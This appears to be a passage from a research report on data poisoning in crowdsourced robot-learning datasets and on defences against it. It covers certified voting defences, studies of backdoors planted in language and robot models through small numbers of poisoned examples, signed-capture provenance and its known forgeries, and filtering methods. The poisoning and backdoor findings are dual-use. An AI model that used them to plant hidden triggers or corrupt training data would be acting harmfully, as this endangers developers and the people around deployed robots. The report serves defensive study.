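In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain certificates by dividing the training data into separate groups, training one model on each, and combining their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only the example itself, so adding a false example cannot move honest ones to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged group always produces the same model.

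Suppose a developer trains 101 models on separate groups of contributors, and they vote 70 to 31 that a robot should stop. An attacker who corrupts one group can at worst move one vote from "stop" to "go", which narrows the gap by two. After 19 corrupted groups the vote is at least 51 to 50 for stopping. A twentieth could reverse it. In general, the number of groups that an attacker can change without reversing a two-way vote among an odd number of models is half the gap, rounded down:

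(70 − 31)/2 = 19.5, so 19.

The content and amount of the attacker's data in those groups do not matter. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the same reasoning covers backdoors if the trigger does not mislead models trained on clean data. That condition can fail. In the Lego experiment, an unfamiliar word made even the unpoisoned robot fail more often. A developer would therefore have to count the votes with the trigger present, but usually does not know what the trigger is.

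Levine and Feizi's guarantees vary greatly with the difficulty of the task. For at least half of the test images, they could certify that the answer would stay the same despite more than 500 added or removed training images for handwritten digits, 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

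*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a reason for such differences. If a learner needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, the number of false examples a dataset of *N* can tolerate is roughly proportional to *N*/*n*, whatever the defence. Voting among models trained on separate groups of examples comes within a constant factor of that limit. For example, if a robot needs 50 demonstrations of a skill, 5,000 demonstrations can train 100 competent models, and if all 100 agree, changing the data in 49 groups cannot reverse the vote. But 100 demonstrations can train only two models, and a single false demonstration could produce a tie.

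### Nineteen accounts

In Levine and Feizi's method, one contributor's examples can end up in many groups. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses each account's permanent user ID to assign the whole account to one group, so an account can corrupt only that group, however many false examples it holds. Cao, Zhang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on their own data and send back changes to the model rather than the data.

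The team spread handwritten digits evenly over 1,000 simulated accounts in 500 groups. With 100 malicious accounts, the models gave a correct and certified answer for 81 percent of test images. The team also used motion readings from the phones of 30 real people to recognise activities such as walking and standing. These readings are closer to crowdsourced sensor data, but the small number of people limits the guarantee. With 15 groups, even a unanimous vote tolerates only seven malicious accounts. Smaller groups would raise that number, but each model would then learn from fewer people and make more mistakes.

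The certificate is based on the number of accounts, not people, so in the 70 to 31 vote it protects against 19 dishonest people only if each has one account. One person with 20 accounts in 20 different groups could reverse the result. If the system assigned accounts at random, some would share a group, so the person would need about 22 on average to reach 20 groups. Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer can simulate many phones. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it depends on the identity checks that Douceur showed to be difficult. Resale also weakens it, because a false batch that arrives under five sellers' names can enter five groups.

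It also covers only the data that the developer divided. If all 101 models start from one model pre-trained on crowdsourced video, anyone who poisoned that video may have influenced every model's vote. The robot also has to query every model each time it acts, and even 101 copies of SmolVLA would have about 45 billion parameters in total.

### When the answer is a movement

Voting works for "stop" and "go" but not for a joint angle, because 101 models would probably give 101 slightly different angles. Hammoudeh and Lowd replace the vote with the median of the models' outputs and certify that the median stays within limits the developer chooses.

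Suppose the models predict a speed for the arm, the safe limit is 0.25 metres per second, and 80 of the 101 predictions are at or below it. The median stays within the limit if at least 51 predictions do, so an attacker can change 80 − 51 = 29 groups without pushing the median over the limit. On ordinary prediction datasets, this method could guarantee up to half of the predictions with 1 percent of the training data corrupted, and up to 30 percent with 4 percent corrupted.

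A robot arm moves several joints at once, and taking the median for each joint separately can produce a movement that no model proposed. If three models each propose moving a different joint and keeping the other two still, the median moves none of them. A certificate for one movement also doesn't cover a whole task, since each movement changes the robot's next observation.

*COPA* (2022) was the first method to certify robots and other agents that learn from recorded behaviour against general poisoning. It works out every course an attacker could force the agent to take, which is possible only when the agent has a few distinct actions with predictable results. Even then, the possibilities multiply so fast that it could cover only 400 steps of a 2,000-step video game.

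Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding noise during training, which limits how much any one episode can influence the result. The average reward after poisoning is then at least

e^(−ε) × (*J* − *b*δ),

where *J* is the average reward with clean data, *b* is the highest possible reward, and ε and δ measure how much the attacker's changes can alter the outcome of training. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, the agent keeps at least half of its reward. In the same game, the method guaranteed this with 7.17 percent of the episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008 percent for *COPA*.

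It also works with continuous movements. The team tested it on a simulated running robot, where the noise alone lowered the average reward from 96.5 to between 83 and 91. But a guarantee about average reward is a weak form of safety, because a robot that keeps half of its reward might still drive into somebody. The guarantee also covers only the conditions in which the developer measured the clean reward, which would normally not include the trigger.

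### Does the number matter, or the share?

Certificates give the amount of false data that cannot change a result. Experiments measure how much an attacker needs in practice, and for language models that amount has been surprisingly small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. To the training text they added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, which would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 it did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

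The result also held for fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This is likely because the clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence against the false association. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. More training on clean text did gradually weaken a similar backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors survive the full process of turning such a model into a finished assistant.

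The number 250 is specific to that attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a language model secretly use a software tool. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the share mattered more for an attack that changes what a model tends to mention, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because every clean example can weaken a general tendency, which is not true of a response to a rare trigger.

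Nobody appears to have tested the fixed-number finding properly on a VLA model. In their projection for SmolVLA's community data, Bühler and Schutera assume that the share of poisoned episodes matters. Like Huang and colleagues, they varied the amount of poison but not the amount of clean data, so the number and share of poisoned episodes rose together. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned episodes fixed while adding clean ones.

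Hu and colleagues ran a test of that kind on a world model, and the extra clean data reduced the poison's effect but did not eliminate it. That attack had no trigger, though, so the clean data could directly contradict the poisoned data.

It is also unclear whether to count episodes or frames, so three episodes cannot be compared directly with 250 documents. The community episodes average about 460 video frames each, so three could supply nearly 1,400 training examples. But those frames closely resemble one another and probably teach the model much less than 1,400 separate recordings would.

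## How well provenance checks establish who recorded what, and where

Mathematical guarantees against poisoning are based on the number of accounts, but a server cannot tell from messages alone whether two accounts belong to two people. Provenance checks add outside evidence, mostly by having a device sign what it records. Suppose a contributor films a statue in a public square and uploads the scan to a mapping company, which uses it to train a positioning system for robots. Before reaching the training set, the scan passes through a sensor, an app, a network, the company's software and perhaps a reseller, and someone could interfere at any of these points.

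### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The phone keeps the private key secret, and anyone can have the public key. To sign the scan *M*, the phone first calculates a short fingerprint of the file called a hash, *H*(*M*). Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The phone then combines the hash with its private key to make the signature:

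*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*M*)).

The company calculates the hash of the file it received and runs

Verify(public key, *H*(*M*), *s*).

A signature check succeeds only if the file is unchanged since it was signed and the signer had the private key that matches the public key used in the check. The company checking the file also has to know whose public key it is using. It learns this from a certificate, which is a statement signed by an organisation the company already trusts. The certificate might, for example, link the key to a genuine phone of a certain make.

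So a valid signature proves that a device or program with access to the private key signed exactly this file. It does not by itself prove that the file came from a camera. Trust can break at several stages:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Check that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Someone stages it or films a screen | Depth sensor, for screens only |
| Sensor to app | Altered software substitutes another image | Attestation; signing in the sensor |
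| Position | A transmitter or altered software supplies a false one | Authenticated satellite signals; other sensors |
| Upload | Someone changes the file | Signature |
| Processing and resale | Someone edits the scan or discards its signature | Custody record |
| Storage before training | An insider or intruder alters the dataset | Custody record |

### The phone and the app

Attestation covers the first steps inside the phone. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes the two best-known services, Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity. When the contributor opens the scanning app, the phone creates a key pair tied to the app and the phone's hardware. The company's server sends a challenge, and the phone returns a signed token describing the app's code and the state of the operating system. Because each challenge is new, an attacker cannot reuse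 an old token.

This should stop simulated phones like the ones that created traffic jams on Waze, since they have no genuine hardware to hold a key. It does less against someone with a real phone. Both services check software when it loads but not while it runs, so an app altered after it loads can still have a valid token.

Few Android apps have used the underlying hardware check. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested attestation for only 0.98 percent of the keys they created. A January 2021 scan of 112,886 randomly chosen apps found five that used it. Some apps may instead rely on Play Integrity, which these counts leave out.

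### Signed photographs and video

The company can use attestation to check the app, but the file also needs its own signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a picture or video. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google applied the standard to the Pixel 10 phone. Before issuing a certificate, Google uses attestation to check that the request came from a registered app on a genuine phone that started up in an approved version of Android. The camera app then signs each photograph, and a protected clock supplies the time even when the phone is offline.

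A valid credential from this system is meant to prove that an approved app on a genuine phone signed the photograph and that nobody has changed it since. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that this depends on the app and operating system being sound and up to date.

In August 2026, Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that somebody who gains full control of an Android phone's operating system can make it sign files that never came from the camera. Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with a credential presenting it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app. Software updates can fix some of the weaknesses that make this possible, but Buchanan argues that they cannot fix hardware flaws in phones already sold. The same problem undermines attestation, which also relies on the phone preventing its owner from tampering with it.

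Dedicated cameras have had similar trouble. In August 2025, Nikon released new software for its Z6III, the first of its cameras to support the company's C2PA service. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, eight days after the release, according to an email to customers published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that the camera could sign image data it had not captured. He later obtained a valid credential for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

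Nikon suspended the service, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this only stopped new users from installing certificates, and cameras that already had one could still sign images. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported.

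The camera signed images it should not have, although the mathematics of the signatures worked throughout. The remedy withdrew trust from honest photographs as well as forgeries. If a developer's only scans of a square had come from this camera, the developer would have had to discard them all or accept the risk that some were forged.

Signing an image closer to the sensor leaves less software in which someone can replace it before it is signed. In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image, an optional mode on iPhone 18 Pro models in which the main camera's sensor itself signs the picture. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor creates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. The sensor signs the raw data together with the earliest time it could have taken the picture. The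 phone's security chip signs the camera settings, and a second timestamp soon afterwards sets the latest possible time. Apple's servers later check that the sensor and phone belong together, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result.

Apple also uses an AI model, whose workings it keeps private, to judge whether the raw data looks like the output of Apple's sensors. If one sensor's pictures drift too far from its expected output, Apple can revoke them all without affecting other phones, which is a much narrower remedy than Nikon's. But Reference Image does not use location, so it could not show that a scan came from the square.

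Video support matters more to robot developers than photograph support, but it is patchy. Google announced in May 2026 that it would add C2PA credentials to video from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Jetstream (2026). As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video. Sony now sells it to individual photographers as well as news organisations. Canon (2026) began offering its system in May for two camera models, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These systems sign pictures, but training a VLA model also requires a record of movements, such as an arm's joint angles. A contributor could pair a genuine signed video with false movement data unless one signature covered both.

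### Where the phone was

A satellite receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive. For each satellite,

distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time).

The signal also carries a navigation message describing the satellite's orbit and clock. A false message or a false arrival time can make the receiver compute the wrong position.

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, authenticates its navigation messages through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025. The satellite broadcasts a short code calculated from the message with a secret key, then releases the key so that the receiver can check the code. To forge a message in time, someone would need the key before its release.

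OSNMA proves that the navigation data came from Galileo unaltered, but not that the signal arrived at the right time. An extra microsecond of delay makes a satellite seem 300 metres further away, even if the message is genuine. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a second service, still in preparation, that will authenticate the distance measurement on another Galileo signal. OSNMA also doesn't protect against jamming, according to GeoConnexion's *New Galileo service adds another layer of protection against GNSS interference*.

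Receiver makers and app developers tested OSNMA with live signals in a public trial that began in November 2021. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, managed the trial and reports in *From Testing to Operations* that performance "consistently met or exceeded expectations", but as the operator it was assessing its own service. Coverage is also incomplete, because many receivers combine GPS with Galileo, and in July 2026 the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* listed authentication of GPS navigation data as a future addition.

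For crowdsourced maps, a larger problem is that OSNMA gives its proof to the receiver in the phone, not to the company that gets the scan. It protects an honest contributor from someone else's false transmitter, but a dishonest one can let the receiver calculate the right position and then use software to report a different one, as Pokémon Go spoofers do. To prevent this, the receiver would have to sign its result, or the company would have to be able to trust all the software between the receiver and the upload.

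The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service to purposes that do not affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems supplement it. A company could use OSNMA alone to label scans, but would also need such a system to steer a delivery robot among pedestrians.

### When sensors agree

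A second sensor can check what the first one recorded. Sony says its cameras can verify that they photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. Hivemapper's hotspot comparison and the Wi-Fi test designed for Waze check location in the same way.

How much a second check adds depends on whether the same trick defeats both. For two checks A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses).

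If two checks each miss 10 percent of false scans and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of false scans get past both. If altered software on one phone can invent the readings for both checks, the second may miss nearly every false scan that the first misses, and so add almost nothing. Agreement between a camera and a motion sensor in the same phone is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two devices whose owners really are strangers to each other.

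Agreement between sensors also proves only what they measure. A depth-camera check should reject a picture of a wall on a screen, but it would accept a wall made of painted cardboard, because that wall is three-dimensional.

### From the upload to the training set

After the upload, the company has to change the scan. It may blur faces, reduce the resolution or pull separate frames from a video. Each change produces a new hash, so the contributor's signature no longer matches. The company needs a custody record that links the new file to the original and shows who made the change.

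The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends a signed, append-only database for this purpose. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

If somebody alters an entry, its hash and every later hash change. Anyone who kept a signed copy of a later hash can detect the alteration. The guidance says to store every permanent change, even a crop, as a new entry and to check the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, the developer should stop training and audit the whole database.

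Provenance checks work well against people who change files after collection. The guidance gives the example of public datasets that are lists of web links. Some links point to expired domains, and anyone who buys those domains can replace the files. For one dataset, $60 was enough to buy control of a useful share of the files. If the list includes a hash of every file, the developer can discard any that have changed. Custody records would also hinder the insider that Hu and colleagues imagined, who rewrites a robot's logged experience before it reaches a world model. For this to work, the robot would have to sign its logs before the insider could reach them.

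Provenance records preserve whatever entered them, including false data. They also depend on intermediaries cooperating, since a reseller who strips the signatures breaks the chain of provenance. A reseller could also film the same task with a second phone and obtain a valid new signature.

### A genuine recording of a false scene

Even if every check works, a signature shows that a device recorded something, but not whether the scene was staged. The NSA guidance says that signed metadata alone does not let anyone determine whether content is "true". The World Privacy Forum also says that C2PA is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

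Soon after Apple announced Reference Image, developers asked what would happen if someone photographed a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, writes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the fraud analysis checks for this. Camera makers may solve this problem, since a screen differs physically from the object it shows. That difference doesn't help with staged scenes, because if a contributor hangs a false street sign and films it, the sensor correctly records a sign that is physically there.

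The same limit applies to demonstrations, since an operator who deliberately drops a part also produces an authentic recording. In probability terms, a valid signature is evidence against staging only if

P(valid signature | staged) < P(valid signature | honest).

Someone with an ordinary phone can sign a staged recording as easily as an honest one, so a valid signature is about equally likely on either and doesn't help tell them apart. A file edited after capture should be much less likely to carry a valid signature, so checking signatures is useful for detecting such edits.

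### Raising costs and removing bad batches

Defenders of signatures can argue that signatures make staging harder even if they don't detect it. If each account must have its own genuine phone, someone who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 phones. Weckert took more than a year to borrow and rent 99 phones for the traffic jam he staged in Berlin, whereas researchers ran 1,000 simulated cars on Waze. Attestation can therefore make mathematical guarantees based on accounts more meaningful.

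This works only if the company can recognise a phone it has seen before. Otherwise, one phone could register many accounts in turn. It also helps little in rarely recorded places, where a few second-hand phones could still form a majority.

Signatures can also limit the damage after someone finds a false episode. The developer looks up the key that signed it, removes everything else signed with that key, and retrains the model. Google can revoke the attestation keys of a compromised Android phone, and *Aegon* (2026), a proposal for recording how AI agents use web content, explains that the phone must then create new keys and register again. But retraining a large model is expensive, and the developer must first notice the false episode.

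This is a strong argument for signing data, even though signatures cannot reveal whether a recording was staged. But no published trial has measured how much signing reduces poisoning in a real collection of robot data.

### Privacy and older phones

Tracing a bad batch requires linking recordings to one another, which the designers of these systems tried to prevent. The Pixel 10 uses each certificate for only one image, so that nobody can connect a person's anonymous photographs with ones posted under their name. Apple puts the same signature on every finished Reference Image. Someone who buys these pictures from a reseller cannot tell whether a hundred of them came from one phone or from a hundred different phones. A company that collects scans through its own app can at least link them by account.

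*Aegon* describes a possible compromise, in which the phone derives a different pseudonym for each recipient from its own key and the recipient's web domain. Each recipient can then link everything it gets from one phone, but different recipients cannot match their records. The scheme was not designed for sensor data, and resale would complicate it, because a developer who bought the same phone's data from three vendors would see three pseudonyms and therefore three contributors.

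Contributors have reason to care about privacy, because many of these recordings show the inside of their homes. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms lists loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. Apple's design requires some trust in Apple. InfoQ reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that the design's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's own cloud.

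Lacking a signature can also harm people. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data may count against a picture, and owners of older phones often cannot supply any. Software can also be an obstacle. *Proteus* (2026), which describes a system for protecting device logs, tested three Android phones from 2017 to 2022. All three were capable of a form of hardware attestation, but Android had no stable public way for third-party apps to use it, so the tests had to simulate that part.

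Excluding these contributors can even make a dataset less safe. Suppose a company receives 980 honest scans, 10 edited ones and 10 staged ones, and half of the honest scans come from phones that cannot sign. If the company rejects every scan without a valid signature, it removes all the edited scans but keeps the staged ones, because the people who staged them deliberately used newer phones that can sign. The dataset now has 490 honest scans and 10 staged ones. The poison rate is still 2 percent, but the share of staged scans has doubled from 1 to 2 percent. The company could instead keep unsigned scans and give them less weight, or accept them where enough signed scans agree.

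### Official guidance and the law

In its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards institute NIST (2025) separates poisoning that degrades a whole model from targeted poisoning and backdoors. It says developers can usually detect general degradation through ordinary performance measures, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". For targeted poisoning, it suggests measures including access controls, data cleaning, and records of a dataset's provenance and integrity. For general degradation, it puts cleaning the data before protecting it with such records. This order matters because records made for an already poisoned dataset would help preserve the poisoned data.

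Besides signed databases, the joint guidance from May 2025 recommends that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a dataset contains no known compromised data. This is useful, but a vendor can honestly certify a dataset whose poisoning nobody has detected. The guidance also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually mean the world has changed, while abrupt ones point to an attack. A backdoor may cause neither kind of change, since performance without the trigger can stay the same. The agencies say it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods for filtering out malicious data.

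NIST's taxonomy and the joint guidance are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will impose a legal duty on systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 5 of its *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. It names data poisoning but does not require signatures or any other specific method.

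The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed that duty from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

The same regulation removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect those in the AI Act, including Article 15, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

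## How well filtering and robust training remove false data

A recording with a valid signature can still show a staged scene or a deliberately bad demonstration, so developers also have to examine what the recordings contain. Filtering removes suspicious data before training. Robust training is designed to limit the effect of bad examples that filtering missed. Most published tests of these methods use honest mistakes or attacks not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knows how the filter works and tries to get past it is harder to stop.

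### Why most flagged episodes are honest

Suppose a developer has 100,000 episodes, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 90 percent of the poisoned episodes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. It flags 90 poisoned episodes and 4,995 good ones, so

P(poisoned | flagged) = 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8 percent.

The detector is still useful, because deleting everything it flags removes nine-tenths of the poisoned episodes and only a twentieth of the good data. But ten poisoned episodes remain, and three were enough in the Lego experiment, though in a far smaller dataset. If the developer banned every contributor with a flagged episode, nearly all of the people banned would be honest. Checking the flagged episodes by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 170 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for the whole dataset.

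### Checks on motion and position

Data collection projects usually begin with simple automatic checks. The robot-data platform in *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) first confirms that no sensor stream dropped out and that the robot moved. It then looks for missing success labels, unusual durations, repeated camera frames and abnormal joint readings, and people inspect a random sample of what is left. For first-person video, *Zeva-Ego* (2026) rejects clips in which a hand jumps implausibly, and *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) removes episodes in which the hands are an implausible distance apart or their movements are barely related.

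The share of data that filtering removes varies widely. *GreenWAM* (2026) kept 1.43 million of 1.44 million clips after a check for idle, duplicated or cut video, while *From Foundation to Application* (2026) kept about half of 20,000 hours. These filters are designed to catch unusable recordings, so neither figure is a detection rate for false data.

Some filters judge whole datasets from a few episodes. *MolmoAct2* (2026) used 38,059 public LeRobot episodes, in 1,222 datasets from 377 users. Its last filter accepted or rejected each dataset according to an automatic score averaged over three sampled episodes. The datasets averaged 31 episodes each. If three of the episodes in a dataset that size were false, a random sample of three would miss all of them 73 percent of the time.

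For position, a phone's motion sensors provide a check. If the phone was at *p*₀ with velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, then after a short time *t* it should be at

*p* = *p*₀ + *vt* + ½*at*².

A satellite position far from *p* is suspicious. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that compare the two positions. Small errors in the measured acceleration accumulate, so over longer periods the phone also needs positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, which are rough but do not drift.

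*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) combines these sources. On simulated driving data, the version that used only network positions caught 81 to 96 percent of false positions and wrongly flagged 5 to 15 percent of true ones. An earlier network-based method caught 63 to 87 percent. In real spoofing trials in a Norwegian village, using ordinary phones mounted in a vehicle, the new method caught only 36 to 54 percent, about the same as the earlier one, because network positions were sparse and noisy. Adding the motion sensors improved detection by up to 32 percent.

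These rates apply to single readings. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, a phone that reports its position every second would produce about three false alarms a minute, so a company would need a rule for combining alarms before it rejected a scan. The team did not train a model on the filtered positions. It also assumed that the phone's owner was the victim of someone else's transmitter rather than the person cheating.

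### Finding copies

Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. To find edited copies, or a second phone's video of the same event, software can convert each clip into a list of numbers describing its content and look for clips with similar lists. The base-rate problem is worse here because the software compares pairs. Among 100,000 episodes there are about 5 billion pairs, so even one false match per million pairs would produce 5,000. Many honest recordings are alike. For example, the market has a glut of clothes-folding videos.

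*SCIZOR* (2025) removes poor and redundant steps from demonstrations, and reports that the two kinds of removal together improved robots' performance by 15.4 percent on average. Removing redundant data is different from removing resold data, because a redundancy filter may discard similar demonstrations from two honest people yet keep a resold recording of an unusual task.

### Scoring episodes by their effect on the robot

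A more direct approach estimates whether each demonstration helps or harms the finished robot. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) train a robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and record each attempt as a success (*R* = 1) or a failure (*R* = −1). In simplified form, a demonstration's score is

average over attempts of *R* × Σ *I*(demonstrated step, robot's action),

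where *I* estimates how much extra training on that step would have raised the probability of the action the robot took. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts gets a negative score, and the developer removes the lowest-scoring ones.

In one test, a flaw in the training data resembled an accidental backdoor. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour, so the robot partly relied on the background. It succeeded in 44 percent of 25 attempts. A robot retrained on data filtered with CUPID succeeded in 84 percent, while a filter based on the general quality of demonstrations brought negligible gains.

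CUPID found the misleading demonstrations because the misleading background was present during testing. If a trigger never appears in testing, it causes no failures for the method to trace. Agia and colleagues used honest demonstrations throughout.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDrop*, score demonstrations without running the robot. For each frame, their method calculates the direction in which training on it would change the model. It then compares this with the direction from similar-looking frames in a small set of verified demonstrations:

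score = cos(*g*(candidate frame), *g*(similar verified frames)).

The method averages the scores over each episode. If the averages appear to form two groups, it removes episodes that clearly belong to the lower-scoring group. If they form a single group, it keeps every episode.

The team tested this on four real-robot tasks, each with 80 demonstrations from skilled operators and 20 from less skilled ones. With filtering, the robot succeeded in 54 of 80 attempts, up from 28. When every method had to remove a fifth of the data, RoboDrop led to 51 successes and a simpler method, which compares demonstrations with verified ones, led to 47. That difference could be due to chance.

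RoboDrop's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad episodes caught and the share of good ones kept, was 95.6 percent at the best possible threshold. If both shares had that value, about 84 percent of flagged episodes would be bad in this test, where 20 percent of the data was bad. In the collection with 100 poisoned episodes among 100,000, the same detector would flag mostly good episodes, and only about 2 percent of those flagged would be bad, solely because bad episodes are rarer there.

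How well a filter works also depends on the kind of error. In simulation, Xu and colleagues altered the movements in some demonstrations and the timing in others. The method from *Quality over Quantity* (2026) perfectly picked out the demonstrations with altered movements, but scored only 0.62 on those with altered timing, where guessing would score 0.5. RoboDrop scored at least 0.96 on both. SCIZOR did no better than guessing on either, although it scored 0.81 on demonstrations by people of differing skill.

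None of these tests included an attacker. RoboDrop might catch some poisoned demonstrations, because a wrong movement in a familiar scene pushes the model away from the verified direction. But Huang and colleagues found this conflict to be mild on average, and averaging over an episode can hide a short wrong movement. Poison designed to stay within normal limits is even harder to find, as SWAAP's near-chance detection scores showed.

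Robust training has a similar weakness. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tested two defences on simulated driving models with a backdoor triggered by other vehicles' movements. Smoothing the recorded paths helped somewhat, mainly against attacks meant to cause sudden braking. Limiting each example's influence on training while adding noise did not meaningfully prevent crashes. The poisoned examples did not produce unusually strong training updates, so the limit had little effect on them.

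### Reputation, caps and vehicle fleets

Developers can also judge contributors by their record. A simple reputation score is

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *r* + 2),

where *a* is the number of accepted contributions and *r* the number rejected. A new account starts at 0.5, and one with 98 acceptances and no rejections has 0.99. The developer can give high-scoring accounts more weight or review them less often. This works against careless people, but a patient attacker can earn a high score with good data first, and honest newcomers start with a disadvantage.

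Capping the number of episodes accepted from each account limits the damage without requiring anyone to detect false data. The average user in the *MolmoAct2* collection supplied about 100 episodes. A cap of 200 would hold each account to about 0.5 percent of the data, though ten Sybil accounts could still supply 5 percent. The cap would also discard good data from the most active contributors. A useful cap would limit each account's contribution to each place or skill as well as to the whole dataset.

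Vehicle fleets that use federated learning bring these ideas together. Each vehicle sends the server an update *u* to the shared model, and ordinary averaging over *n* vehicles gives

new model = old model + (1/*n*) Σ *u*.

Because a single extreme update can distort this mean, robust rules limit the size of updates, take the median for each parameter or discard outliers. The FoolsGold rule gives less weight to contributors whose updates are suspiciously similar, as updates from Sybil accounts often are. Another rule, CONTRA, also uses reputation scores.

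Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, tested 14 rules for combining vehicles' model updates on pictures of traffic lights, with an attacker controlling 5 of 20 simulated vehicles. Even plain averaging kept an accuracy of about 98 percent or more under six of the seven poisoning attacks. The seventh attack, which planted a backdoor and amplified the malicious updates, cut plain averaging's accuracy from 99.7 to 51.3 percent. Under that attack, the median kept 99.0 percent and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, kept 99.4 percent.

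FoolsGold and CONTRA scored 51.2 percent with no attack. This looks like failed training rather than a flaw in using reputation. The failed runs repeatedly gave accuracies of 51.20, 45.88 and 2.92 percent, which add up to exactly 100. The pictures show red, green and yellow lights, so each of these models probably gave the same colour for every picture. FoolsGold also reached about 97 percent under two of the attacks. Still, a developer who adopted either rule with these settings would have lost more accuracy from the defence than from most of the attacks.

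Mia and Amini give no detection or false-alarm rates for individual vehicles. They measured ordinary accuracy, so a rule that scored 99 percent under the backdoor attack may still have let the backdoor in. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning generally, tests whether such rules keep backdoors out. In its tests, medians and trimmed means did not stop attackers who took part in several rounds with a low poison rate, because their updates differed only slightly from the shared model. No robust combination rule reliably stopped attacks that optimised the trigger during training. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges that its outlier filter needs an honest majority, which is the limit that breakdown points describe.

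### Detecting a backdoor in a trained model

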